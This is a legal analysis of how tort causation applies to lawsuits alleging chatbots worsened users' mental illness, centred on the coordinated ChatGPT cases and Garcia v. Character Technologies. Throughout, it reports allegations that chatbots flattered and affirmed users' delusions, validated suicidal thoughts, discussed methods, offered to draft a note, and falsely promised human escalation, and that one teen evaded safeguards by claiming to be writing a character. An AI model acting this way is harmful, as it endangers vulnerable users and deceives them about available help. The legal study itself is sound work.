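# Legal causation when a chatbot worsens a user's existing mental illness

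## The claims and what a claimant must prove

People with depression, bipolar disorder, psychosis or suicidal thoughts, and the families of some who have died, are suing the developers of AI chatbots, alleging that weeks or months of conversation made an existing illness worse. The developers answer that the illness came first. The suits fall under tort law, the part of private law that lets an injured person claim money from someone whose wrongful conduct caused the injury. In each suit, a court has to decide whether the developer caused the harm and, if so, how much of it the developer must pay for, given that the user was already ill.

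Most of the suits are in California. On February 3, Judge Stephen Murphy, in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), grouped twelve suits against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431) so that one judge could manage them together. The families were still litigating when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* on December 1, 2026. In the memorandum supporting the petition, the plaintiffs' lawyers wrote that chatbots can aggravate a user's existing mental illness and can also help bring on new illness. Causation is hardest to settle in the aggravation cases because the developer can point to a rival cause documented in medical records.

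Adam Raine's parents brought one of the twelve suits after their 16-year-old son died by suicide. As Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI's lawyers replied that his full chat history "shows that his death, while devastating, was not caused by ChatGPT". They cited his statements that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used the chatbot. They also said that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times, and that he had said people he trusted ignored his cries for help. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI wrote that its response had to include "difficult facts" about his mental health. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that the company was blaming everyone else, including Adam for breaking its terms of use.

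These points support separate legal arguments. The years of suicidal thoughts bear on whether ChatGPT caused the death, and the hundred referrals bear on whether OpenAI was careless. The ignored cries for help and the terms of use bear mostly on how to divide the loss if OpenAI is one of several parties at fault.

### The steps of a claim

Negligence is the most general tort. To succeed, a claimant must prove duty, breach, factual cause, proximate cause and damage.

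A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm a given class of people, such as a product's users. Breach is a failure to take that care. Factual cause is the link between the breach and the harm, which courts usually test by asking whether the harm would have happened without the breach. Proximate cause, also called scope of liability, excludes harms that are too remote from the wrong or outside the risks that made the conduct wrongful. Damage is the harm suffered, such as hospital bills, lost wages, pain and suffering or, where the user has died, the surviving family's losses.

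To establish factual cause, a claimant must prove that the developer's breach made her illness worse. This is easy to miss when the evidence is a long chat log, because proof that talking to the chatbot every night made her worse is not enough. She must connect the harm to the careless part of the developer's conduct, whether that was a design that favored agreement over accuracy or a missing warning. If a carefully built chatbot would have left her just as ill, the developer's carelessness did not cause the worsening.

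Product liability offers a second route. Under strict liability, the claimant must prove that the product had a defect, either in its design or because the maker failed to warn of a risk it knew or should have known about. She must still prove cause and damage, but not carelessness. Claimants usually plead both routes. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for instance, alleges defective design and failure to warn in both strict liability and negligence, and each of those four claims alleges that the wrong was a "substantial factor" in the injury. OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT is a product. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) noted that the company's filings describe it as a "software-based service".

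The Judicial Council of California publishes model instructions for civil juries, known as CACI. *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024) requires the claimant to prove that the defendant was negligent, that the claimant was harmed, and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm. Duty is not on the list because the judge has already ruled on it. For negligence in making a product, *CACI No. 1220. Negligence* (2025) also requires proof that the defendant designed, made or supplied the product.

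Commentators expect causation to be the hard element to prove. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a post on a University of Minnesota law journal's site, predicts that the negligence and wrongful-death claims will probably be decided on causation and depend heavily on the facts of each case.

### Who decides, and how sure they must be

Whether a duty exists is a question of law, which the judge decides for a whole category of conduct. The California Supreme Court explained in Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery Co. (2011), quoted in the Judicial Council of California's notes, that if judges decided duty on the details of each case, they would also be deciding breach, which is the jury's job. Both judge and jury consider foreseeability. The judge asks whether this general sort of carelessness is likely enough to lead to this general sort of harm. Jurors consider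 the particular facts, first in deciding whether the defendant was careless and again in deciding whether the injury was a proximate result. A judge could therefore accept that developers owe care to users with mental illness, and a jury could still find that one developer took enough care or could not have foreseen one user's injury. Breach and cause go to the jury as long as reasonable people could disagree about them.

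Because the course of a mental illness is outside jurors' ordinary experience, expert witnesses give opinions on it to a "reasonable medical probability", and the jury decides how much weight to give them. Presiding Justice McConnell (2015) reviewed a cancer case that used the same approach, *Uriell v. Regents of University of California*. A jury had found that a San Diego hospital diagnosed Barbara Kastan's breast cancer too late, in 2007, and that the delay led to her death in 2010. The family's expert had testified that with a timely diagnosis she would, to a reasonable medical probability, have lived ten more years. The hospital's owner challenged the basis of that opinion and the use of the standard substantial-factor instruction, but the appeal court upheld the verdict. The hospital's liability rested on the harm its delay added to a disease she already had.

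The standard of proof in a civil case is the preponderance of the evidence. Under the Ninth Circuit's model instruction for federal trials, jurors must weigh all the evidence, regardless of which side presented it, and find the claim "more probably true than not true". California's civil courts apply the same standard, which is far lower than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. It may also be lower than the standard an expert uses at work, and a psychiatrist used to the thresholds of published research would need the difference explained. *What an expert needs to know to testify on causation*, in Plaintiff Magazine, advises trial lawyers to explain the civil standard and the legal definition of cause to their experts beforehand.

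A jury that thinks the claimant's account of the cause is 55 percent likely must find for her on that point, and she can then recover for all the harm she has proved, with no reduction for the remaining doubt. If the jury puts the likelihood at 45 percent, she recovers nothing.

### Being liable and paying a share

Whether the developer is liable and how much of the loss it must pay are separate questions, but people confuse them because the user's earlier illness can affect both.

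In California, a user's existing illness does not by itself relieve a chatbot's developer of liability. Yanez v. Plummer (2013), an appeal court decision cited in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation*, held that a defendant cannot escape responsibility merely because some other person, condition or event was also a substantial factor in the harm. An illness is a condition in this sense. To defeat the claim on factual cause, the developer needs the jury to accept that the same harm would have happened without its wrongful conduct.

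The loss is divided only after liability is established. The familiar example is comparative fault, which reduces damages by the claimant's own share of responsibility. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 405. Comparative Fault of Plaintiff* (2026), the defendant must prove that the claimant was negligent and that her negligence was a substantial factor in her harm. Suppose a jury is barely persuaded that a developer's wrong caused losses of $500,000, and finds the user 20 percent responsible and no third party at fault. She receives $400,000. The jury's doubts about causation, even if considerable, do not reduce her award.

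Having an illness is not negligent conduct, so it does not count as comparative fault. A developer that seeks lower damages because of the illness needs a different argument, such as that the illness would have caused some of the loss anyway.

### What the user brought and what the conversations added

A pre-existing vulnerability is any diagnosed illness, past episode, current symptom or latent predisposition that the user had before the conversations at issue. It helps to sort these vulnerabilities by the user's condition when the conversations began.

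Some users have only a latent predisposition, such as a raised risk from family history, that has never produced symptoms. They and their doctors may not know of it. Others have had an illness that is now in remission, such as a depression that lifted years ago. A third group has a diagnosed illness that is stable under treatment. These users may work and sleep normally, but their stability may depend on continuing medication or therapy. The rest already have active symptoms, such as depression, mania, delusions or suicidal thoughts, when they start using the chatbot.

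The user's condition when the relevant conversations began affects what each side can argue. A developer cannot respond to a predisposition that no one has detected, and it will learn of a stable illness only if the user mentions it, but active symptoms may be visible in the messages. Active symptoms also give the developer its best argument that the harm was already developing. A user who had gone four or five years without symptoms can cite that history in response. The same person can have an undetected predisposition, a stable illness and active symptoms at different times, so the parties may dispute when the relevant conversations began.

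Amplification means making an existing symptom or risk worse, earlier or longer, as distinct from creating it from nothing. A chatbot could contribute to it in five ways:

- Triggering is the start of an episode that was not under way. For someone with a latent predisposition it is a first episode, and for someone in remission it is a relapse. Jacob Irwin, who according to Steakin (2025), in *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis*, had no previous diagnosis of mental illness, alleges that ChatGPT led to manic episodes and delusions. The lack of a diagnosis leaves open whether he had a predisposition.
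- Hastening brings forward an episode or a decline that was coming. The user loses the healthy time in between.
- Deepening makes an episode more severe, as when an odd suspicion hardens into a fixed delusion. John Jacquez, the plaintiff in the suit that Futurism described in *Reality Break*, alleges that ChatGPT pushed his existing condition into a crisis that put him in hospital repeatedly.
- Prolonging makes an episode last longer or recovery take longer, even if the worst day is no worse.
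- Displacing help means that the user turns to the chatbot instead of a doctor, a relative or a prescribed treatment. The replies need not worsen any symptom directly.

The last of these can be hard for other people to see. Advocate Magazine's *ChatGPT will see you now* (2025), which is written for plaintiffs' lawyers and openly takes their side, recounts the suicide of Sophie, a young woman with no history of mental illness. Her mother wrote that ChatGPT had helped Sophie "build a black box" that hid the depth of her distress from the people around her. The family does not blame ChatGPT for her death.

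The five often occur together. A user who gives up treatment, for example, may relapse sooner, more severely and for longer. Lawyers still have reason to distinguish them because the proof differs. Hastening requires evidence of dates, deepening evidence of severity, and displaced help evidence of what that help would have achieved.

### Maya

Maya is an invented user, and her story is fictional. She has the same age and diagnosis as Michael Lines, the plaintiff whose complaint Tech Justice Law filed in July 2026, but she is not a portrait of him or any other litigant.

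Maya is 34 and has bipolar disorder, an illness in which periods of depression alternate with mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy that can bring delusions. She has been stable on medication for four years. She tells a chatbot her diagnosis and talks to it every night for eight weeks. She believes she has a special mission, and the chatbot's replies affirm the belief. When she complains that her medication dulls her, its replies support the complaint. She stops taking the medication, becomes manic and is hospitalized. She loses her job and remains depressed. She had also missed appointments with her psychiatrist, who failed to follow up.

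## The lawsuits and what they say about users' prior conditions

By December 1, 2026, the twelve suits that Judge Murphy grouped in February had grown to 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In a Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP), one judge handles the shared evidence and motions, but each claimant keeps a separate suit, and the suits need not go to trial together.

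### The coordinated proceeding

The plaintiffs' lawyers asked to coordinate eight suits, and four more joined before the hearing. The suits came from Los Angeles, San Francisco, San Diego and Alameda counties. OpenAI supported the request, but Matthew Raine, Adam's father, and First County Bank, the executor for a woman whose son killed her, opposed it. The San Francisco Superior Court order also halted the suits and barred further challenges to the pleadings until a coordination judge took over.

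That judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs in August 2026, made up of four co-lead counsel, one liaison counsel and a six-member steering committee. He told the lawyers he would restructure the team if they failed to cooperate, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By then the defendants included Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI.

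The lawyers' case for coordination was that the suits are nearly alike. All eight of the original suits concern GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in May 2024, and all blame the same features:

- a memory that kept personal details from one conversation to the next
- humanlike mannerisms
- sycophancy, meaning a tendency to agree with and flatter the user
- prompts to keep talking
- constant availability

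The lawyers wrote that the only remaining appreciable differences among the suits were that five involve a death, two involve minors, and four rely on criminal statutes. They did not list the users' earlier mental health, although OpenAI's defense in Raine depends heavily on it.

Individual histories do not prevent coordination in California. In Ford Motor Warranty Cases (2017), which the lawyers cited, a judge refused to add 460 car warranty suits to a coordinated group because each vehicle had its own repair history. The appeal court found no basis for the refusal. A psychiatric history is much harder to interpret than a repair record, but a judge could still manage the evidence about design and testing once and leave each user's history to that user's own case.

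The group of suits has kept growing. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued in California over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel had already filed about a dozen suits against OpenAI in California. They filed four more on October 14 and expect those to join the proceeding.

### Suits outside the proceeding

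Emily Lyons, who administers the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, is suing OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco. Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Connecticut and then himself. First County Bank represents Adams's estate in a state court suit over the same chatbot conversations.

Other developers face similar claims. Gavalas v. Google concerns the Gemini chatbot, and the Raines' law firm noted in May that plaintiffs had also sued over Anthropic's Claude (Edelson PC, 2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June, and the attorneys general of eight other states followed on October 14, 2026, mainly alleging that the company made unfounded safety claims about its products (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

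Suits by victims of a user's violence also raise the question of whether a developer is liable for someone else's crime. Examples are First County Bank's suit and one over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. In the Florida State case, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. These suits matter here only where they bear on harm to the user.

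### Users with no reported history

Mathias Habib, from Rabieh, Lebanon, was 15 when he died by suicide in April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family alongside the Social Media Victims Law Center, says he was a healthy boy with no history of mental health issues and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. He had used ChatGPT since 2023, first for schoolwork and photo captions. His father says the conversations that mattered took place within about three months.

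The family alleges that after Mathias mentioned a book about the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT began acting as a philosophy mentor and introduced dark existential ideas he had not asked about. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. The family also alleges that when Mathias began expressing suicidal thoughts in late March, ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert emergency services, and that its replies romanticized death. The three suits that Tech Justice Law announced together that week plead product liability, negligence, invasion of privacy, wrongful death, manslaughter and deliberate aid and encouragement of suicide.

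If a jury accepts that Mathias had no earlier illness, OpenAI cannot blame one, as it does in Raine. But a clean history at 15 is weaker evidence than it would be in an older person, because serious mental illnesses often first appear in the late teens or twenties. OpenAI could argue that an illness was about to emerge anyway. It would need evidence for that, and the lack of a diagnosis is not evidence of an emerging illness.

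Allan Brooks was 48 when he sued. The plaintiffs' summary of his case lists an "AI-related delusional disorder" as his injury. It mentions no earlier illness but does not allege that he had none. If he had never been ill before, his age would make it harder to argue that he would have had a first episode without the chatbot. He pleads design defect and failure to warn, in both strict liability and negligence, and unfair business practices. Jacob Irwin, who was 30 and reports no previous diagnosis, makes the same claims and alleges suicidal thoughts as well as delusions.

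The parents of Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide at 23, allege that ChatGPT did more than aggravate a mental illness. They allege that, after its upgrade to GPT-4o, it caused both his illness and his death, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). Their suit is one of four that rely on criminal statutes through negligence per se, a doctrine that lets a claimant use the breach of a safety law to show carelessness. All four cite California's law against aiding or encouraging suicide, and the Shamblins also cite the manslaughter statute. The other three suits concern Amaurie Lacey, who was 17, Joseph Ceccanti, who was 48, and Joshua Enneking.

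Mariah Hill and Garrett Works sued OpenAI in October, alleging that several months of using ChatGPT left them with psychosis, a loss of contact with reality. Both are recovering. Their lawyers say that ChatGPT exploited Hill's longing to communicate with someone who had died and Works's wish for a reliable source of information. Neither wish is an illness, although OpenAI could argue that bereavement contributed to Hill's condition.

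Plaintiffs with no history of mental illness can tell a simpler story, but their claims are harder to prove scientifically. They must show that talking with a chatbot can bring on a mental illness, while plaintiffs who were already ill need only show that it can make one worse.

### Users with a diagnosis

Michael Lines, a 34-year-old with bipolar disorder, sued in July 2026 after surviving a suicide attempt. He told ChatGPT about intense delusions, and he alleges that the lack of safeguards let it drive him deeper into them and encourage the attempt (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a disabled man whose manic thinking and behavior the chatbot allegedly encouraged. The suit pleads defective design and failure to warn.

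On this account, Lines already had delusions when he shared them, so his claim is that the chatbot deepened them. Much will depend on when the delusions began. If they started before he opened the chat, OpenAI can argue that a manic episode was already under way. If they developed over many exchanges, the log may show what he believed at the start and how much that belief had changed by the time of the attempt. Because he is alive, he can also testify, and experts for both sides can examine him.

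John Jacquez, who was already ill before his alleged crisis, sued in Alameda County and joined the coordinated group the day before the January hearing. His hospital records could help both sides. They date each admission and describe his symptoms at the time, but they may also record causes unrelated to a chatbot, such as missed medication.

### Users already suicidal or delusional

Adam Raine's parents and OpenAI agree that he was suicidal while he was using ChatGPT, but they disagree about when his problems began. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, his parents describe a hopeful student who was thinking about medical school and began using ChatGPT regularly for homework in September 2024. By late fall he was writing to it about anxiety, loneliness, the recent deaths of his grandmother and his dog, and suicide. He attempted suicide in March 2025 and died on April 11.

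The parents allege that ChatGPT validated their son's darkest thoughts, discouraged him from letting his family see signs of what he planned, presented itself as the one who understood him best, discussed methods of suicide and offered to draft a note. They bring seven claims: strict liability and negligence claims for both design defect and failure to warn, plus unfair competition, wrongful death and a survival action. A survival action is a claim the dead person could have brought, which passes to his estate.

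According to the complaint, as reported by Fortune (2025), Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times, and OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm. The flags help the family's case because they suggest that the company could detect the risk. The difference in mentions is weaker evidence, since a reply that urges a user to call a suicide hotline also mentions suicide.

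The family links Adam's decline to OpenAI's decisions. They allege that in May 2024 the company replaced a rule that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss self-harm with an instruction to stay in the conversation, and that in February 2025 it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. They say that after the second change, Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, and the number of messages with self-harm language grew tenfold. Worsening depression could also explain this rise. To distinguish the two explanations, an expert could check whether use also jumped among comparable teenagers after February, or whether the tone of ChatGPT's replies to Adam changed at that time.

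Both estates in Soelberg's case plead that ChatGPT worsened delusions he already had. Lyons alleges that over several months and hundreds of hours, ChatGPT confirmed his fear that his family was spying on him. She describes a delusional world that he "was more than ready to believe", according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. First County Bank alleges that ChatGPT accepted "every seed" of his delusional thinking and built on it. Lyons adds that the deaths would not have happened but for his "relationship" with ChatGPT. A court would still have to decide which part of that relationship was the developer's wrongdoing.

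Joshua Enneking's mother alleges another kind of causal link in his suicide in August 2025, which followed months of ChatGPT use. The plaintiffs' memorandum gives his age as both 32 and 26. Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* gives no history from before the conversations. His mother alleges that ChatGPT affirmed his belief that suicide was the only way out, gave him practical instructions, and told him that someone would escalate the chat to the police if he described an imminent plan. She alleges that he spent hours giving such details on his last day, but no human review existed and nobody came.

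The promise of rescue could matter even if Joshua was severely ill before he ever used ChatGPT. His mother could try to prove that, without that false assurance, he would have sought help elsewhere. She would not have to prove that the promise made his illness worse. OpenAI's best reply would be evidence that he would not have contacted anyone else.

### OpenAI's answer in Raine

On November 25, 2025, OpenAI filed its first answer in the litigation over ChatGPT and suicide. It denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and pleaded in the alternative that, to the extent the death had any "cause", his misuse of the chatbot had caused or contributed to it "directly and proximately, in whole or in part". Defendants often plead this way, and this is not an admission.

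The denial relies first on his health, particularly the years of suicidal thoughts he had described to ChatGPT. According to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*, the company also said he had a history of depression and was taking a medication that could worsen suicidal thoughts. The medication would be a rival cause, and experts could compare the date he started it, and the dates of any dose changes, with the course of his messages.

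The account of Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts comes from his own messages to ChatGPT. A teenager's description of his past is evidence, but it is not a medical record, and a court would want to compare it with what doctors, teachers and relatives saw. If he told ChatGPT that he had been suicidal for years, his parents can also argue that such a clear statement of his vulnerability should have led to more careful treatment.

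OpenAI answers that ChatGPT did respond, directing him more than 100 times to "crisis resources and trusted individuals", according to the filing quoted in Metz's *In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen's death*. That number does not settle whether the product was reasonably safe. A referral may do little if the next reply returns to the dangerous subject, and the family alleges that this happened repeatedly. But the unheeded referrals are some evidence that a better-designed chatbot would not have changed the outcome either.

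The company then argued that Adam had broken its terms of use. *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* lists three of the rules: users under 18 need a parent's or guardian's consent, nobody may use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and nobody may bypass its safeguards. OpenAI also cited a clause in which users agree to use ChatGPT at their "sole risk" and not to treat its output as their only source of truth.

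Both sides accept that Adam got around the safeguards. His parents allege that he did it easily, by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as that he was "building a character". OpenAI considers this misuse, while the family considers it evidence of a defect, because a 16-year-old in crisis could get past the safeguards with a simple excuse.

OpenAI also pleaded that the harm resulted at least partly from Adam's failure to heed warnings, get help or take reasonable care, and from the "failure of others to respond to his obvious signs of distress". The word "obvious" may be awkward for OpenAI at trial. If his distress was obvious to the people around him, the family will ask why it was not also obvious in months of messages about suicide.

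OpenAI also raised two defenses that have little to do with Adam's history. It said GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release, and it invoked Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that has largely protected online platforms from liability for content other people post. It remains uncertain whether the law also protects a company from liability for text its own AI system generates.

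Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the answer "disturbing". He said OpenAI had ignored the evidence that it rushed GPT-4o to market without full testing and twice changed its Model Spec, the rulebook for the model's behavior, to require ChatGPT to engage in discussions of self-harm. He said the company had also failed to account for Adam's final hours, when, by Edelson's account, ChatGPT offered a "pep talk" and help with the note. He responded to the argument about the terms of use by saying that Adam had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

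OpenAI's answer focuses on the years before Adam started using ChatGPT, while Edelson's reply focuses on the company's conduct and the end of Adam's life. A jury could accept much of both accounts, because Adam could have had suicidal thoughts for years and still have been alive that spring without the conversations of his last months.

The full transcripts may eventually show which account is stronger. OpenAI objected that the original complaint quoted the chats selectively, and filed them under seal. In a December 17, 2025 update, OpenAI wrote that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed and that the company would follow the court's decision about the public record.

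### What courts have decided

Garcia v. Character Technologies was the first of these cases to produce a significant ruling. Megan Garcia sued the developer of Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. Users of the app talk to invented characters. Garcia alleged that months of conversation had made her son dependent on the app and that his mental health had declined after he started using it.

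In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed Megan Garcia's design-defect and failure-to-warn claims to go forward while leaving open whether the chatbot was a product. At that stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would support a claim, so the ruling did not test whether the app had harmed her son Sewell. The parties announced a settlement on January 7, 2026, without publishing its terms. Mondaq noted that they settled before the court reached the merits. A settlement binds only the parties and sets no precedent on causation.

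In the Lyons ruling of April 2026, Chief District Judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to dismiss or pause the federal suit under the Colorado River doctrine, which lets a federal judge step aside when a state court is hearing a parallel case. He doubted that the state case would resolve the federal one. He reasoned that whether GPT-4o's design caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's suicide. A failure-to-warn claim also depends on what OpenAI knew or should have known about each risk, and the risk that Soelberg would harm himself may differ from the risk that he would harm his mother.

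He treated causation as a separate question for each harm, even when both are attributed to the same conversations. He did not decide whether ChatGPT caused either death, or whether Soelberg's paranoia would have led to the deaths without it.

As of early December 2026, no reported ruling has decided whether a chatbot caused or worsened a user's mental illness. The court in Raine has not ruled on duty, defect or causation. Judge Schulman's reported orders concern the management of the cases, and the parties are still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

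## Negligence and product liability as two descriptions of the developer's wrong

Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service affects the causation analysis as well as the label on a claim. Negligence and product liability define the developer's wrong differently, so jurors deciding what would have happened without that wrong must imagine a different change to the events under each theory.

Maya's lawyer, for example, could use the same chat log to allege that the developer tested the model carelessly, that the model was too ready to agree with its users, or that nobody warned her about this tendency. If the claim is careless testing, the jury has to decide whether a proper test would have exposed the problem and whether the developer would then have fixed it, before it can consider how Maya would have fared. If the claim is bad design, the jury can go straight to how she would have fared with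 a chatbot that did not affirm her mission. If the claim is a missing warning, the jury assumes the chatbot behaved exactly as it did and decides what Maya would have done after reading the warning.

A claimant can plead all of these together, as Kristie Carrier did in *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), her San Francisco suit over the death of Alice Carrier.

### Negligence

The careless conduct in a negligence claim may be a decision the developer made long before the user signed up, or a failure to act on the user's messages. According to McGuireWoods, Zane Shamblin's parents allege that OpenAI was careless because it accumulated extensive data about his suicidal thoughts while ChatGPT kept validating them.

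The user's illness matters here mainly because of what the developer knew or should have known about it. Maya typed her diagnosis into the chat, so her lawyer can argue that the developer owed her more caution than it owed a user who had disclosed nothing.

A negligence claim is often weakest in linking the careless act to the harm. If a developer skipped a test that its model would have passed, skipping it did not cause the harm. If the alleged wrong is releasing the model at all, the jury must consider which chatbot Maya would have used instead, and an older model or a competitor's might have agreed with her just as readily. The comparison is easier for a narrower wrong, such as failing to adjust the chatbot's replies after she disclosed her diagnosis.

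### California's two tests for a defective design

Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978) concerned a worker struck by falling lumber as he scrambled clear of a high-lift loader that had become unstable on sloping ground. The California Supreme Court set out two ways of proving that a design is defective. A claimant can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Alternatively, she can show that the design caused her injury, and the design is then defective unless the manufacturer proves that its benefits outweigh its risks.

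The consumer expectations test is objective, so neither Maya's own expectations nor her psychiatrist's decide it. Her illness is still relevant, because people with bipolar disorder will foreseeably use a general-purpose chatbot. Jurors can ask whether an ordinary user would expect the chatbot to support such a person's wish to stop taking medication.

In Soule v. General Motors (1994), the same court confined this test to cases in which jurors can judge safety from everyday experience. Developers will argue that language model training is far outside that experience. Claimants can answer that jurors can judge the replies without understanding the training, just as a driver can know that brakes should work without understanding metallurgy. No appeal court has settled this for chatbots. Soule also allows experts to testify about what a product's users expect if those users are a limited group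 whose experience jurors do not share. That could help in a case against a companion app marketed to teenagers, but probably less in one against ChatGPT.

Under the risk-benefit test, jurors consider the gravity and likelihood of the danger, the feasibility and cost of a safer design, and what users would have lost under that design. Vulnerable users enter this calculation as a group. If a memory feature seriously harms one in 10,000 of its 500 million users, that is 50,000 people, but the other 499,950,000 may find it useful. A claimant therefore does better to propose a change that operates only when a user shows signs of illness than one that removes the feature for everyone.

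Many American states require a claimant to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, but California does not. Its courts require the manufacturer to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, but the claimant must still prove that the design was a cause of her injury, which is hard to do without describing a safer design.

The alternative design must also address the plaintiff's particular harm. McGuireWoods lists the safer designs that the Shamblins propose, including actually refusing or ending the conversation when a user raises self-harm and responding more strongly to crises. Those changes might have altered the last hours of their son's life, but they would have done little for Maya, whose conversations were about a special mission and her medication. She needs evidence about a chatbot that recognized signs of mania or agreed with her less readily.

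### Warnings and users who may not believe them

California's strict liability for failure to warn covers risks that were known, or that the best available science could have revealed, when the product reached the user. A negligence claim depends on whether a reasonable company would have warned of the risk. The claimant must show that ordinary consumers would not have recognized the danger, and that the lack of a warning was a substantial factor in her harm.

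A product can be harmless to most people and still need a warning. In Livingston v. Marie Callender's (1999), a man with asthma had a catastrophic reaction after eating restaurant soup that contained monosodium glutamate. A California appeal court allowed his strict liability claim to proceed, applying the rule that a seller may have to warn of an ingredient to which a substantial number of people are allergic. By analogy, a chatbot developer might have to warn of risks to people with depression or bipolar disorder, because those conditions are common, but might not have to warn of a susceptibility that only a handful of people share.

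The harder question is whether the user would have heeded the warning. Some states presume she would have, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Federal courts applying California law refused to make that presumption in Motus v. Pfizer, a suit by a woman whose husband died by suicide soon after his doctor prescribed the antidepressant Zoloft. She lost because she had no evidence that a stronger warning would have changed what the doctor did.

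The California Supreme Court was more generous to plaintiffs in Himes v. Somatics (2024). Michelle Himes had depression and alleged that electroconvulsive therapy had left her with brain damage and memory loss. The court held that she could prove causation by showing that her doctor would have passed on a stronger warning and that a prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment, even if the doctor would still have recommended it.

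In both cases, a doctor stood between the manufacturer and the patient. A chatbot's user normally has no such intermediary, so the jury has to consider her own reaction. If courts adopted the Himes standard, they would need to decide whether a prudent person "in her position" has a stable illness or is already delusional.

The timing of a warning could decide Maya's claim. When she signed up, she was well, knew her diagnosis and saw a psychiatrist. A specific warning that the chatbot could reinforce a person's false beliefs as they become manic might have led her to mention the chatbot at her next appointment, or to ask a relative to watch for changes. By the sixth or seventh week, she might have dismissed the same warning or taken it as proof that someone wanted to obstruct her mission. A general notice that the chatbot can make mistakes would probably have made little difference at either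 time.

The person who needs the warning may be someone other than the user. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Megan Garcia alleged that if she had known the dangers of Character.AI, she would have kept her son away from it and looked for further help. The defendants objected that she had not alleged any habit of reading warnings or restricting his use of technology. Judge Anne Conway, who heard the case in federal court in Florida, knew of no authority that required a claimant to plead such a history, though Florida law would still let the defendants argue at trial that Garcia would not have read a warning. Her theory would not work for most adult users, because their relatives cannot control what they use.

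The Shamblins allege that an adequate warning would have made their son skeptical and prompted him to seek help from other people. He cannot testify about that, so a jury would have to infer it from how he responded to other advice.

### Product, service or speech

Strict liability applies only to products. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two mushroom collectors became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia to identify what they could eat. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but left open whether software could be one. According to McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), the defendants in Garcia relied on the prevailing theory that software is not a product.

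Judge Conway rejected an all-or-nothing answer. She began with Florida's product liability rules, whose examples are physical objects such as cars and water heaters, and noted that courts generally do not count ideas, words or images as products. Courts had disagreed about whether online platforms are products. In Brookes v. Lyft, a Florida trial court had treated the Lyft app as a product because the claimant alleged that its design had distracted a driver, who then hit the claimant.

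She then divided Garcia's allegations in the same way. The sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide were content. The design choices included the failure to confirm users' ages, the characters' human mannerisms, and the lack of reporting tools or any way to exclude indecent material. The harmful conversations, she wrote, "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". She therefore treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app and not from the ideas expressed in it.

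She also allowed a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component, based on the allegation that Character Technologies had built its model with Google's technology and help.

Judge Conway's reasoning leaves a difficulty for later cases because a chatbot's design can be hard to separate from its content. A missing age check is plainly separate from anything a character says, but human mannerisms are less so, because they consist largely of words such as "uhm". Sycophancy, the feature at the center of the ChatGPT suits, is a trained tendency that users experience only as sentences. Claimants can argue that the tendency is design and the sentences are evidence of it, while OpenAI can argue that both are content. Judge Conway did not have to resolve that problem, and her ruling does not bind California judges.

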